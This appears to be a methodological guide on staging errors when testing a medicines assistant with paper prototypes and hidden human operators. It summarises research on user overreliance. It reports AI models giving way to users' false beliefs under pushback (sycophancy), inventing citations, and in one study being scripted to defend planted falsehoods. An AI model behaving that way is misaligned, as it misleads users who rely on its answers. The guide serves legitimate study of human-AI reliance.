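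The team solved this by combining people with existing software, in a different way for each feature. When the assistant had to take account of the user's text, the team machine-translated that text into another language and back, which lost some of its meaning, much as a program might. Picking the translator's second, third or fourth suggestion lost more. When the assistant had to generate text, four operators each wrote a reply that was good in only one respect, either staying on topic, reading fluently, matching the surrounding text or adding specialist knowledge. A fifth produced random words. A "meta classifier" then combined these into a single reply, and the team could change the type of error by giving one operator more weight than another.

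Yang and colleagues describe a single project and do not measure how closely these errors resembled a real system's. Limiting what each operator sees still seems sound, because an operator who can't see the whole problem can't solve it. A team using paper prototypes could do this by asking one colleague to write a fluent answer without the leaflet and another to add facts without seeing the question.

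Some of the technical assumptions are now out of date. The specialists judged that rewriting a passage in a more positive tone was not feasible, because training a model to do it would take something like 50 million pairs of sentences, which nobody was likely to have. Chatbots now do this routinely. A deck based on that advice would have shown the assistant failing at a task that today's users take for granted. Round-trip translation is probably outdated too, because a current translator would return most texts nearly intact. It is worth recording a deck's date and the model its assumptions came from, and checking those assumptions again before reusing the deck.

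### Taking the choice away from the operator

Jansen and Colombo suggest deciding beforehand how many errors of each kind a session will contain and letting software assign them at random, so that the operator only has to identify the ingredient. With a paper prototype, the facilitator can draw from a shuffled stack of slips labeled "right", "omission", "invention" and so on, and hand over the matching card. This requires almost nothing extra and would have stopped the students from singling out coconut oil. But the facilitator can no longer adjust the errors to the conversation, errors may cluster by chance, and the proportion of each kind is still a guess. People also still write the cards, and their common sense influences what they write. Jansen and Colombo proposed the method without testing it.

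Researchers can also choose every error in advance. Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) did this in *Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models*, a study of 77 people who worked with GPT-4. The researchers had the model introduce false details into a summary of a scientific article and into travel advice for Copenhagen, then selected 11 for the summary and 20 for the travel advice by hand. In one, sneezing flushed out "cells" instead of "particulates". Because every participant saw the same planted errors, the researchers could count how many survived in each final text. But the result depends on which errors the researchers choose. If they choose subtle ones, every participant looks overreliant. Most of the studies in the review by Blanchard and colleagues planted or selected their errors in a similar way.

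The third remedy is to copy wrong answers from an existing model's transcripts, which also means that no person writes the wording. The team puts its questions to the model, a pharmacist marks the replies, and the team copies the wrong ones onto cards. Belikova and Rykov call these errors natural, and call errors that somebody inserts on purpose synthetic. They find that natural errors are closer to what users will encounter, but that their number and kind are hard to control. Synthetic errors can cover every kind evenly, but they may carry traces of the method that produced them.

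In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, the researchers chose which answers would be wrong but let ChatGPT write the supporting explanations, and 3 of the 12 explanations for wrong answers contradicted themselves. In one, ChatGPT wrote that more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, then gave populations of about 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent. Few people writing a wrong answer for a prototype would include figures that refute it. Participants agreed with wrong answers 83 percent of the time when the explanation was consistent and 70 percent when it was not, so a prototype with only consistent, human-written mistakes may overstate how often people would accept a model's real ones.

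Models that imitate people seem to tidy up errors too. In *Simulating Students' Java Programming Errors with Large Language Models* (2026), a model imitated programming students' mistakes. Reviewers took 84 percent of its 196 attempts for human work and rated their errors as more plausible than real students' errors, 4.27 against 3.78. The model mostly produced clean, textbook mistakes, whereas 28 percent of the real ones fitted no listed category. Part of the rating gap arose because the scale favoured errors with a single identifiable cause, but a team that judges its cards by plausibility would be applying much the same scale.

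Copying wrong answers from a real model takes time and expert help. In interviews that preceded the main experiment of *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, ChatGPT's first reply was wrong in 13 of 48 cases. At that rate, a team would need about 45 questions to collect 12 wrong answers, and more if the model errs less often. The team can speed this up by making the model's task harder, for instance by withholding the leaflet it would normally consult. Belikova and Rykov call the resulting errors semi-natural and warn that they overrepresent whatever kind of failure the altered conditions cause.

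The pharmacist should mark the replies with a checklist of error types at hand, because any mistake the pharmacist misses goes into the deck as a correct answer. In *An Expert Schema for Evaluating Large Language Model Errors* (2026), no more than three of ten experts mentioned any particular type of hallucination unprompted. They rarely noticed invented citations until they had a list, and one expert noticed only because their own name was wrong.

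Sometimes the team has no comparable model to copy from, for example because the assistant depends on hospital records that no outside model is allowed to read, or on a sensor still in development. The team then has to write the errors itself, but it can at least draw their types at random and base some of them on documented failures. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, discussed by Blanchard and colleagues, a tribunal held an airline responsible for misleading information from its chatbot even though the correct information was elsewhere on its website. The team could imitate that case with a card that contradicts the leaflet on the table. Results from such a deck show how people react to these particular mistakes, but they provide little evidence about mistakes nobody thought of.

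For an ordinary text assistant in late 2026, comparable models are easy to find, and copying from them is usually worth the effort. Copying also combines well with the other two remedies, because the team can take the wording from transcripts, lock it in the repository, and randomly assign the mistakes to participants. Another model's errors may not closely match those of the finished product, which is a separate problem.

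### Which tasks get errors, and in what order

If the warfarin card is wrong for everyone, the team can't tell whether people accepted it because of the card or because the question was confusing. The team can solve this by rotating the errors across versions of the deck. Suppose a deck has 12 questions and three wrong cards. With four versions, each question can have a wrong card in exactly one. Questions 1, 5 and 9 have wrong cards in the first version, 2, 6 and 10 in the second, and so on. With eight participants, two see each version, so every question gets two reactions to its wrong card and six to its right one. The team then has to write wrong cards for all 12 questions instead of three.

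Three wrong cards in 12 is probably more than the finished assistant would produce. At one wrong answer in 50, though, most 12-question sessions would contain no mistake and would teach the team nothing about overreliance. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* made half the answers wrong. More errors yield more evidence per participant, but they also give her more chances to conclude that the assistant is useless and stop reacting as a typical user would.

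Evidence on the order of errors is mixed. In *The Role of Domain Expertise in User Trust* (Nourani, King and Ragan, 2020), 116 people reviewed a system's labels for 40 pictures of insects and similar animals. Of these labels, 21 were wrong. Some participants saw all the wrong labels first and others saw them last. People with training in entomology trusted the system much less when the errors came first. Novices trusted it about equally in both cases, apparently because they couldn't spot the errors.

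Pesenti, Tentori and colleagues (2025), in *Human Cognitive Biases in Explanation-Based Interaction*, found much weaker effects in two experiments with 713 people, who corrected a fictitious program's attempts to locate faces in blurred photographs. When the program's performance changed within a session, the order of better and worse performance slightly affected how much people agreed with it. When the change came between sessions, order did not affect agreement. Order did not affect ratings of trust in either case. In *I know it's not right, but that's what it said to do* (2025), task order was also uncorrelated with trust in a deliberately bad chatbot, although the pilot had suggested that early mistakes would lower trust for the rest of the session.

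The effect was strongest when every error came at one end of the sequence and participants could recognise the errors. A team can shuffle the questions separately for each participant and reshuffle if all the cards with wrong answers land together at the start or end. This matters more if some participants are nurses or pharmacists.

### The wording of confidence

The students in the kitchen study gave away their wrong answers by lowering the confidence score. Someone writing cards can do the same by adding "probably" or "I think" to the wrong answers. Participants might then reject those cards because of the hedge, and the assistant would look safer than it is.

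Park and colleagues avoided this by assigning the tone at random, regardless of which error the text contained. Hedged versions used words such as "might" and "perhaps", neutral ones "likely" and "suggests", and confident ones "definitely" and "without doubt". Participants' odds of reporting an error were almost 40 percent lower with the confident tone than with the neutral one. Their agreement and stated trust hardly changed, so a questionnaire about those would have missed the effect.

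The simplest approach is to write every card in the deck in the same tone, as close as possible to the one the product will use. If the team wants to compare tones, it needs to write two versions of every card, for correct and incorrect answers alike, and choose between them by coin toss.

### A fallback for unforeseen questions

Even with a thorough deck, somebody will ask a question it doesn't cover, such as "What if I take them six hours apart?" Google PAIR's *Errors + Graceful Failure*, a chapter of a guidebook for designers, advises that a system unable to answer should explain why and suggest what the user can do next. In its example, a travel service that lacks the data to predict next year's flight prices suggests checking again in a month. A fallback card for the medicines assistant could read, "I don't have enough information to answer that. A pharmacist can tell you." The facilitator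 uses it for every question outside the deck and writes the question down.

The fallback card can bias the results. An assistant that admits ignorance seems careful, which may make participants trust its other answers more, and many real chatbots would have attempted a reply. If the facilitator needs the card more than once or twice in a session, the deck needs more answers. A few trial sessions will turn up most of the questions the deck doesn't cover, much as Kelley's first participants supplied the sentences for the calendar program.

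Participants may also challenge an answer by asking "Are you sure?" Liu and colleagues instructed their model to stand by its planted errors in the article summary, and to justify the false travel advice to anyone who asked about it. To do the same, a paper prototype needs a second card for every answer, including the right ones, because a participant might notice if only some answers had a defence. Scripting the assistant to stand firm also assumes that the real product would do so. ChatGPT sometimes changed its answer when the people interviewed for *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* challenged it, and in two cases the change led them from a wrong answer to a right one.

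In the main experiment, the same researchers let participants write a follow-up question but never showed a reply. This takes no preparation, keeps the material identical for everyone, and still collects the questions as useful data. With bare answers, 65 percent of participants wanted to ask a follow-up question after a wrong answer and 71 percent after a right one, so wanting to ask more did not indicate that they had noticed a mistake.

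## How staged mistakes differ from a real model's

The team that prepares a paper prototype decides how many mistakes the cards contain and where they appear, whereas nobody chooses the pattern of a language model's mistakes. The model makes more mistakes on some kinds of question than on others, usually in the same assured tone it uses when it is right. It may give a different answer when asked the same question again. It may also drop a right answer because the user disagrees, cite an article that doesn't exist, or carry an early mistake through the rest of a conversation. Cards can reproduce some of these behaviors well and others hardly at all.

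### How often the assistant is wrong

Suppose the finished medicines assistant gets 1 answer in 100 wrong. The chance that a participant meets at least one mistake in 12 questions is then:

1 − 0.99¹² = 0.11, or 11 percent

If the assistant gets 1 percent of answers wrong, there is a 38 percent chance that it would correctly answer all 96 questions from eight participants. The worked example of overreliance rates used 24 decisions about wrong advice, and the team would need about 200 participants to collect that many at the real error rate. The team therefore stages three mistakes in each participant's 12 answers, which is 25 times the real rate.

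Participants therefore see mistakes much sooner. In a shuffled deck, the first wrong card comes up third or fourth on average, whereas a user of the finished assistant would get about 99 right answers before the first wrong one. Participants also catch more mistakes. If someone recognises 40 percent of the wrong answers she sees, she has a 78 percent chance of catching at least one of the three in the session. At home, she would catch one mistake in every 250 answers on average.

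Catching a mistake tends to lower reliance. After spotting the wrong warfarin card, the participant will probably read the next cards more carefully and reject some that she would have accepted at home. This lowers the overreliance rate and makes the assistant look safer than it is. Her trust may have been far too high before she caught the mistake, and a few weeks of right answers might well restore it to that level, but the session's total doesn't show either.

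Research on human labelling suggests the same. *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (2026) reports a "prevalence effect", in which people miss a target more often when it is rare. When the target was present in only 10 percent of cases, individuals in one experiment missed it in more than half of those cases. As it became more common, they missed fewer targets but raised more false alarms. Unlike a participant with a headache, those people knew what they were looking for. But if the effect carries over, a deck full of wrong cards would make the participant reject more right answers as well as more wrong ones, so overreliance would look too low and underreliance too high.

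It is less clear how long the extra caution lasts. In *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), 36 people completed six programming tasks with a coding agent. In two tasks, the agent's code had a silent defect, which passed the automatic checks, and in two others it had a visible defect, which failed them. Participants caught 12 of the 24 silent defects that came straight after a visible failure. When one correct task came in between, they caught 1 of 11, but those 11 tasks came from only six people, so this second figure is very uncertain. Overall, participants caught about 40 percent of silent defects whether or not they had already seen a visible failure.

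If caution fades that fast, the spacing of the wrong cards matters a good deal. With three mistakes in 12 cards, mistakes are separated by only about two right cards on average, and by chance there may be none. When it shuffles, the team can require at least two right cards between mistakes. It can also report each participant's first wrong card separately, since nobody can have caught a staged mistake before then. With eight participants this leaves only eight decisions, but they are the closest to what an unsuspecting user would do. Giving each participant a single wrong card would lower the rate to 1 in 12, but the team would then need 24 participants to get its 24 decisions on wrong cards, and the rate would still be eight times the real one.

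Even staging mistakes at the right rate would not make the test realistic, because some mistakes are much harder to catch than others. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites two systems whose accuracy differed by only 0.3 percentage points. To reach the same reliability, people had to review 39 percent of one system's work and 30 percent of the other's.

### Where the mistakes fall

Jagged capability is a model's tendency to fail at things people find easy while succeeding at things people find hard. It makes a model's mistakes hard to guess, because people expect a machine to struggle where they would. The design students in the kitchen study were following that expectation when they chose mostly understandable errors.

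*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) is a benchmark of 544 questions that most people can answer without special knowledge but that models sometimes get wrong. One shows a picture of coffee mugs and asks how many of those at the front have no steam rising from them. Another asks for the colour of the third letter of each word in a neon sign. The researchers started with failures that people had posted on social media, then wrote new questions of the same kinds. They kept a question only if at least one of five models got it wrong at least once in four tries. Even specialists looking for simple failures had to test their questions to find out which ones models got wrong, and a team that makes up an assistant's mistakes for paper cards has no such check.

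The kinds of mistakes models make are also changing. Of the wrong answers that Kelly and colleagues recorded, 73 percent involved visual perception, and giving the models more time to reason helped much less with visual perception than with text. Simple text questions now expose fewer mistakes than they used to. The website of SimpleBench, a set of more than 200 trick questions in text, used to state that people beat every model, with people scoring 83.7 percent and the best model 81.9 percent. The site has since struck out that statement. The human score came from only nine people, but models are clearly getting better at such questions.

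For the medicines assistant, this suggests that the worst surprises may come from photographs. The assistant might correctly explain a rare drug interaction and then miscount the tablets left in a blister pack. A deck of typed questions and answers would never show that. To discover such a mistake, the team has to try its own questions and photographs on a comparable model. The facilitator can then stage it on paper by giving the participant a printed photo of the pack and a card with the wrong count.

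### Whether users react to the difference

These differences matter little unless users' responses to a mistake depend on where it falls and how many others they have seen. Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026) tested both factors with 577 adults in the United States in *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*. Participants watched ten demonstrations of a tool that draws diagrams from written instructions. Before each result appeared, they guessed whether the tool would succeed, earning 10 cents for a correct guess. Depending on the group, the tool failed one, three or five times, on either the simplest or the most complex diagrams.

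Participants then bid for the chance to use the tool themselves. For each new diagram, they named the most they would pay from money the researchers had given them. A successful diagram earned 50 cents. A random draw set the price, and anyone who had bid at least that much paid it and used the tool. Under this rule, people do best by bidding what they think the chance is worth.

The average bid was 27 cents after one failure, 24 cents after three and 21 cents after five. Someone who expected the tool to keep succeeding at the demonstrated rate, and who cared only about average winnings, would have bid 45, 35 and 25 cents. Participants had to write their own instructions for the tool, which is a good reason to bid less than that. But their bids also responded only weakly to the number of failures, falling by 6 cents instead of the calculated 20.

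Participants responded even less to whether the errors fell on easy or hard diagrams. The average bid was 23 cents after failures on easy diagrams and 25 cents after failures on hard ones, a difference that was not statistically significant. Anthis and colleagues had expected a clear effect, because earlier studies had found that people think less of a system that fails on easy tasks. They suggest that users can tolerate an odd pattern of failure as long as they can see what the pattern is.

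If users care little whether a failure is one a person would make, a deck of humanlike mistakes may give roughly the right picture of how willing people are to use the assistant. Participants also responded only weakly to the error rate, which is mildly reassuring for a team that stages 3 mistakes in 12. However, the lowest rate in the experiment was 10 percent, ten times the imagined assistant's rate.

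However, the experiment leaves the main question about overtrust open. Participants watched demonstrations of one kind of task, and the researchers showed them every failure and then a summary of the error rate. The failures also followed the order of difficulty, which made the pattern easy to learn. A user of the medicines assistant has many kinds of questions, and nobody tells her which answers were wrong, so she can lower her reliance only in response to mistakes she notices. Bidding to use a tool is also a different decision from accepting a particular wrong answer.

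Where failures occur does seem to affect what people think of a system. In the same experiment, failures on easy diagrams lowered participants' ratings of how useful AI is to them more than failures on hard ones did. Among people who rarely or never read or watch anything about AI, five failures on easy diagrams also led to lower bids than five on hard ones. Anthis and colleagues found this second effect in an exploratory analysis, so it needs repeating, but a team whose users are new to AI should take it seriously.

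In *How humans evaluate AI systems for person detection in automatic train operation*, Müller (2025) found a larger effect on ratings. In the first of three experiments, 33 people rated a simulated AI that was supposed to highlight every person near a railway track. Müller had made all the highlights by hand. Ratings averaged 95 out of 100 when the AI missed nobody, 66 when it missed people who were hard to see, and 54 when it missed people in plain sight. So a mistake lowered ratings by 29 points even when the people missed were hard to see, and by 12 more when they were obvious.

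The consequences of a mistake mattered more than either. The average rating was 36 when the AI missed a hard-to-see person on the track just in front of the train, and 82 when that person was far away and off the track. Participants gave these ratings even though Müller had told them that the AI could not judge danger. A deck in which every wrong card could cause serious bleeding may therefore draw harsher judgements than one that mixes serious and trivial mistakes, which is closer to what a real assistant would produce.

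These participants could also see every mistake, because the original image lay beside the highlighted one. When people have to find a mistake themselves, their success depends heavily on what kind of mistake it is. In the experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues, the share of participants who caught and fixed the silent defect ranged from 8 percent in one task to 75 percent in another. A team that happened to write three mistakes of the easily caught kind would conclude that its users were alert.

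### Fluent and confident wording

Paper prototypes reproduce a model's wording better than its other properties. Blanchard and colleagues note that a model's right and wrong answers can be equally fluent, confident and coherent, and answers written on cards can be too. Length is harder to reproduce. The sample cards for the medicines assistant are a sentence or two long, while a chatbot may write several paragraphs.

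Length alone makes an answer more convincing. Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, showed 301 people answers from three models and asked how likely each was to be right. In the second of two experiments, the researchers varied the length of the explanation and how sure it sounded, and longer explanations raised people's confidence in the answer. For one model, the long explanations had a median of 115 words and the short ones 34, and a third version gave only the answer with a phrase such as "I am sure".

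Long explanations did not help people tell right answers from wrong ones. The researchers measured this by the chance that a participant rated a right answer higher than a wrong one, so guessing would score 0.5. Participants scored 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with none, which is not a meaningful difference. The models' internal probabilities did much better in the first experiment, at about 0.75 or above, so they contained information about likely mistakes that the models' wording did not convey.

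The three models, GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 and a version of GPT-4o, are now outdated, and current ones make fewer mistakes. But the result about length concerns readers more than models, and there is little reason to think that readers have changed. In a later experiment with 1,364 people, *Large Language Models are overconfident and amplify human bias* (2025) found that seeing a model's answer raised people's confidence in their own, most clearly when the model's stated confidence appeared beside it. A deck of one-sentence cards for a product that writes paragraphs will therefore probably understate overreliance. Facilitators can easily correct for this by counting the words in a comparable model's replies to similar questions and writing the cards to that length.

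Hedged wording is harder to stage faithfully. Steyvers and colleagues estimated what would happen if the model expressed uncertainty whenever its internal probability was low. People's confidence then came closer to the model's real accuracy, although their own answers did not improve. If a team tried this on paper but hedged only the wrong cards, it would be testing a model that hedges exactly when it is wrong. A fairer deck would also hedge some right cards and leave some wrong ones unhedged, in proportions taken from a real model if possible.

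### Different answers to the same question

A card says the same thing each time, and a model may not.

A real model can answer a question correctly when a team tries it, then get the same question or a close variant wrong when a user asks. Kelly and colleagues tested 18 models on a benchmark that groups questions into families of four closely related versions. On a single try, the five best models answered 96 to 98 percent of questions correctly. When they had to be right every time, across repeated tries and all versions in a family, their average fell to 86 percent, with individual models between 80.5 and 92.4. All five could solve every family at least some of the time, so the errors reflect inconsistency rather than a lack of ability. These are not everyday error rates, because the researchers selected questions that models tend to get wrong.

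If the medicines assistant answers a particular question correctly 97 percent of the time, and its failures are random, the chance that all eight participants get the right answer is 0.97⁸, or 78 percent. In about one study in five, at least one participant would get a wrong answer. With cards, all eight hear whatever the team decided.

A model might also answer one phrasing of a question well and another badly. A facilitator, however, recognises "Can I take ibuprofen with warfarin?" and "I'm on warfarin and my back hurts. Is ibuprofen OK?" as the same question and hands over the same card for both, just as Kelley would have understood "630" as a time.

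The difference affects users as well as the record of errors, because users can check an answer by asking again. A real assistant that contradicts itself gives them a reason to doubt it. Blanchard and colleagues found that noticeable inconsistencies are associated with less reliance on wrong answers. A deck that gives the same answer every time removes this cue and may make users look more gullible than they are. But a live model that repeats a mistake three times may convince a user who was right to doubt it.

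A team can imitate the variation in a real model's answers by asking a comparable model each question several times, in different wordings. The team prints the replies to each question and puts them in an envelope, and the facilitator draws one without looking whenever a participant asks that question. With a good model, most envelopes will contain only right answers, so participants will rarely see a mistake. The practical compromise is to stage a contradiction for one or two questions, where the first card is wrong and a participant who asks again gets the right one. This shows how people respond to an inconsistency, but not how often they would encounter one with a real model.

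### Giving way to the user

Models sometimes change an answer because the user disagrees with it, a tendency that researchers call sycophancy. This matters for overtrust because the assistant may endorse a user's mistake. For example, a participant who believes that ibuprofen is safe with warfarin may well ask, "It's fine to take them together, isn't it?", and a sycophantic assistant may agree. A paper prototype can't reproduce this response to her belief if the team chose the answer card beforehand.

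The team could give its follow-up cards a fixed rule, such as "give way after the second objection", but models differ in what makes them change their answers. Huang and Zhang (2026), in *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy*, tested eleven leading models by replaying conversations in which a user objected to the model's verdict on a short moral scenario. Some objections stated the opposite opinion, while others only challenged the answer. The researchers compared each replay with an otherwise identical one without the objection.

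The models' ranking under one kind of objection was almost unrelated to their ranking under the other. When the user stated a contrary opinion with fair confidence, GPT-5 mini changed its verdict 38 percentage points more often than without the objection, but when the user mildly disputed the answer, the increase was 5 points. For Claude Haiku 4.5, the increase was 13 points for the opinion and 22 for the dispute. Claude Opus 5's verdicts barely changed under either. In most models, both kinds of objection had much more effect on questions where the model's answers were already divided.

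When a model changes its answer, the new answer can also be better. Huang and Zhang saw one model redo its arithmetic under pressure and correct itself, while another gave up right answers without showing any working. A facilitator who follows a single rule for all objections therefore doesn't imitate any particular model.

A real model can also give way when a user persists. In *SPINE*, Tang, Wei and colleagues (2026) had a language model play a stubborn user who was sure of something false and brought a new argument each time. They counted a model as giving way when it asserted the false belief as a general truth. The four commercial models gave way on 25 to 51 percent of 100 such beliefs within five turns, and on 65 to 97 percent within 25 turns. These figures include 2 to 8 cases in each hundred in which the model never gave the right answer to begin with. In one conversation, the user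 insisted that traffic lights detect cars by weight. The model correctly explained that they detect metal, still held firm at the ninth turn, and gave way at the twelfth.

Few people would argue with a medicines assistant for 25 turns, and a simulated user may push in ways that real users do not. But the five-turn figures are high enough to matter, and a five-turn exchange could easily happen in a session. A deck whose assistant never changes a correct answer under pushback would make most current products look more reliable than they are.

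To stage giving way somewhat realistically, the team needs separate follow-up cards for a stated opinion ("I thought it was fine") and a challenge ("Are you sure?"). It can try each on a comparable model ten times. If the model gives way three times, the facilitator draws from ten slips, three of them marked "give way". This works for one or two objections. After that the facilitator has to improvise, and whether the assistant gives way depends on the facilitator's own reasons rather than on how the model behaved.

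### Invented sources

Models sometimes cite articles, trials or court cases that don't exist. One of the 12 regular AI users whom Dissanayake and colleagues interviewed before their experiment remembered finding such a citation, and said that it "snapped me out of it". Blanchard and colleagues report that courts in several jurisdictions have sanctioned lawyers for filing documents with fabricated citations. Checking citations is part of a lawyer's job, so even people who ought to look up a reference can evidently accept it because it looks right.

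A false reference is easy to print on a card, and the "invention" column of the error repository already contains a trial that never took place. Checking that reference is harder to simulate on paper. A user of a real product can tap a link and find that the page is missing or says something else, but a participant in a session has to ask a person for the source, which takes more nerve. Fewer people may check, and the team would then underestimate users' scepticism.

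The team can place the source cards face down within the participant's reach, so she can turn one over without asking. For an invented source, the card reads "Page not found". For a real source that does not support the answer, the card reproduces the relevant passage. Correct answers need source cards too. If the participant searches for an invented trial on her phone and finds nothing, she has the same experience as a user of the product.

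The content of a false reference should come from a model where possible. A person writing in a hurry tends to put something like "a 2021 trial", and a full reference with names, a journal and page numbers would probably be harder to doubt.

### Errors that build up

Mistakes in a long exchange can affect each other, while in a short one each answer can be right or wrong by itself. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* distinguishes several ways an AI agent can go wrong in a task of many steps. Repeated exposure means that more steps give more chances for error. With a 1 percent error rate at each step, a 50-step task has a 39 percent chance of containing at least one error. Contamination means that the agent stores a mistake and reuses it. Drift is a gradual departure from the original goal or plan, and a cascade is one mistake that affects several later steps.

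The medicines assistant might record that a participant takes one tablet a day when she takes two. Every later answer about her dose, the reminder it sets and the refill it orders would then be based on the wrong number, and none of them need look odd. The programming experiment had confidence ratings for 43 tasks in which participants submitted code with an unfixed silent defect. In 34 of those tasks (79 percent), the participant rated their confidence that the code met every requirement at 4 or 5 out of 5.

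A deck of cards can't branch far enough to reproduce how a model's mistake carries into its later answers. If the participant can respond to each answer in three ways, an exchange of five answers needs 1 + 3 + 9 + 27 + 81 = 121 cards. A person who makes up the later answers instead would have to remember the planted mistake and reason from it consistently, without drawing on what they know to be correct.

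A model's mistake can also end up in the user's own work. In *Emerging Reliance Behaviors in Human-AI Content Grounded Data Generation*, Ashktorab, Desmond and colleagues (2025) studied 34 people who wrote answers to staff questions with a model's help. Participants often added the model's text to an answer they had already got right, even when the two conflicted. A paper slip with the options "take both" and "take one" doesn't let participants do this. If people will use the product to write, the session should include some writing, such as a note telling a relative which tablets to take and when.

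A printed transcript is probably the best substitute for the build-up itself. The team holds several long conversations with a comparable model, chooses one in which an early mistake went uncorrected, and gives the participant the whole exchange to read as if it were hers. When she reaches the end, she decides what to do. This preserves the model's chain of mistakes, but she did not take part in the conversation and may read it more attentively than she would have read her own. The other option is a single scripted path, which need not be very long to be realistic. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* cites a survey of 86 deployed systems in which 68 percent ran for at most ten steps before a person intervened.

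### What paper can carry

| Property of a model's errors | Does a paper deck carry it? | Workaround |
|---|---|---|
| Low frequency | No. At a realistic rate, most sessions would contain no mistake. | Keep right cards between the wrong ones, and report each participant's first wrong card separately. |
| Jagged capability | Only where somebody already knows that the model fails. | Put the session's questions and photographs to a comparable model, and place mistakes where it fails. |
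| Fluent, confident wording | Yes. | Match the length and tone of a real model's replies on right and wrong cards alike. |
| Variation across repeats and rephrasings | Poorly. The same question always gets the same card. | Draw from several printed replies, or stage one contradiction on purpose. |
| Giving way to the user | For one or two objections. | Write separate follow-up cards for opinions and challenges, and draw the response in the proportions a real model shows. |
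| Invented sources | The reference, yes. The broken link, only roughly. | Lay out source cards face down, including "Page not found", and allow the use of a phone. |
| Errors that build up | No, apart from a single scripted path. | Hand over the transcript of a real long exchange and ask for a decision at the end. |

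## Running the session when a person plays the AI

The cards determine the assistant's answers, but a person still has to hand them over. That person might pause too long before giving a wrong answer, read it in a doubtful voice, or ask "Are you sure?" just as the participant writes down a dangerous decision. Any of these can change the overreliance rate, even with the same deck.

### The running order

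A session with 12 cards should fit into about an hour, with roughly half of that for the main tasks.

In the introduction, the facilitator explains that the participant will try an early version of a medicines assistant, that the team is testing the assistant and not her, and that she can stop at any time. The participant then signs the consent form. The facilitator should read the explanation from a sheet, because small differences in wording can change how people judge the assistant. In *Conceptual Metaphors Impact Perceptions of Human-AI Collaboration*, Khadpe, Krishna and colleagues (2020) found that people rated a travel assistant as easier to use when it was compared to a toddler or a teenager than when it was compared to a professional. The sheet should describe the assistant the way the product's welcome screen will, including any notice that AI can make mistakes.

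The participant then does a practice task. She asks something harmless, such as when the pharmacy opens on Sundays, and gets a correct answer. She writes her decision on a slip and turns over a source card. This teaches her the routine and lets the person playing the AI find a steady pace. The team leaves the practice task out of the results.

During the main tasks, the facilitator hands the participant one task at a time and doesn't comment on the AI's answers or the participant's decisions. "Thank you, here is the next one" is enough. If the participant asks whether an answer is right, the facilitator can say, "Do whatever you would do at home."

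The interview follows the last task and any final trust ratings. It should start by asking how the participant thinks the assistant works, before anyone mentions an operator. Khadpe and colleagues used this question to find out who suspected a person was involved without planting the idea. The order matters because people find a deception easier to recognize once they know about it. In *Love, Lies, and Language Models* (2025), participants exchanged messages with a language model and a person, both posing as human. Only some reported brief doubts about the model during the study, but 20 of 22 identified it once they knew that one partner was a model. The researchers attributed this to hindsight.

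The debriefing comes last. The facilitator explains what was staged and corrects every wrong answer the participant saw.

### One person or two

A facilitator working alone has to listen, find the right card, watch the participant, take notes and keep a neutral expression. With two people, the facilitator talks and the operator only chooses cards. The researchers and designers Schlögl and colleagues interviewed blamed slow replies on typing, too much information to follow at once and lack of training. One recommended giving the operator a single, well-defined job. If only one person is available, a fixed script and a video recording make the work manageable.

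Porcheron, Fischer and Reeves (2020), in *Pulling Back the Curtain on the Wizards of Oz*, show in detail how two people can share the work. They studied their own sessions, in which 21 participants gave spoken commands to a robot vacuum cleaner. One researcher stood beside the participant and explained each task. The other sat in the same room with a laptop, apparently observing, and secretly controlled the robot's voice and movements. The two could not openly discuss their next step, so they relied on a shared protocol and their practice in trial sessions. When the robot stalled, the first researcher remarked that it seemed to have a problem. The second then made it say "I have a problem", and both stayed in their roles.

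The operator in those sessions worked from prepared replies with gaps to fill in, such as "Ok, I will clean [zone] now", and a fallback for requests that made no sense. When one participant told the robot to "move", a word the researchers had not planned for, the operator accepted it, wrote the decision on a sticky note and accepted the same word from later participants. When another participant announced a new area to clean without saying where it was, the operator replied "Sorry, I don't understand your request" instead of the scripted "Where should I clean?". The researchers acknowledge that this could count as an operator error.

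A paper session needs the same kind of log. If one participant asks about "blood thinners" and the operator takes this to mean warfarin, the next participant who uses the term should get the same card. The operator answers questions outside the deck with the fallback card. The facilitator should not explain an answer or supply a missing fact, because the assistant would then seem to have more information than its cards contain.

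Few researchers report preparing operators or checking their work. Riek (2012), in *Wizard of Oz studies in HRI*, reviewed 54 experiments with robots published between 2001 and 2011. Researchers reported training the operator beforehand in only 5.4 percent of them, and measuring the operator's errors in 3.7 percent. Jansen and Colombo repeat the second figure as the share of studies that included deliberate errors, but Riek wrote "measuring wizard error", meaning mistakes the operator made in playing the part. Some researchers may also have trained their operators without reporting it.

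Operator error is fairly easy to measure in a paper prototype test. After the sessions, a colleague compares the recordings with the script and counts how often the operator handed over the wrong card, broke a rule or added a remark. With eight participants and 12 questions each, the team might report errors in 3 of 96 answers.

### What changes when a person answers

Participants can behave differently with a human operator even when nobody has told them one is there. *Differences in User Responses to a Wizard-of-Oz versus Automated System* (Thomason and Litman, 2013) compared recordings of students using a spoken physics tutor. A hidden person marked 21 students' answers right or wrong, and software marked the answers of 25 others. Everything else about the tutor was the same.

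Students tended to use more words when the hidden person was marking than when the software was. When asked how the directions of two forces compared, nine students answered "they are opposite" to the hidden person and three answered just "opposite". With the software, two gave the full sentence and eight gave the single word. One student took almost four seconds to pronounce "yes" to the software.

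The operator never spoke to the students, so a human tone of voice can't explain the difference. Thomason and Litman suspect that students had more confidence in the operator, who marked answers more accurately than the software. The software judged only 87 percent of answers correctly, and most of its errors were right answers marked wrong. Students may have learned to give it short, careful replies. The researchers suggest that operators could make deliberate mistakes to get more realistic behaviour. A deck that includes wrong cards already builds in such mistakes. Their explanation is a guess, because the students came from two separate experiments and nobody asked them what they believed about the tutor.

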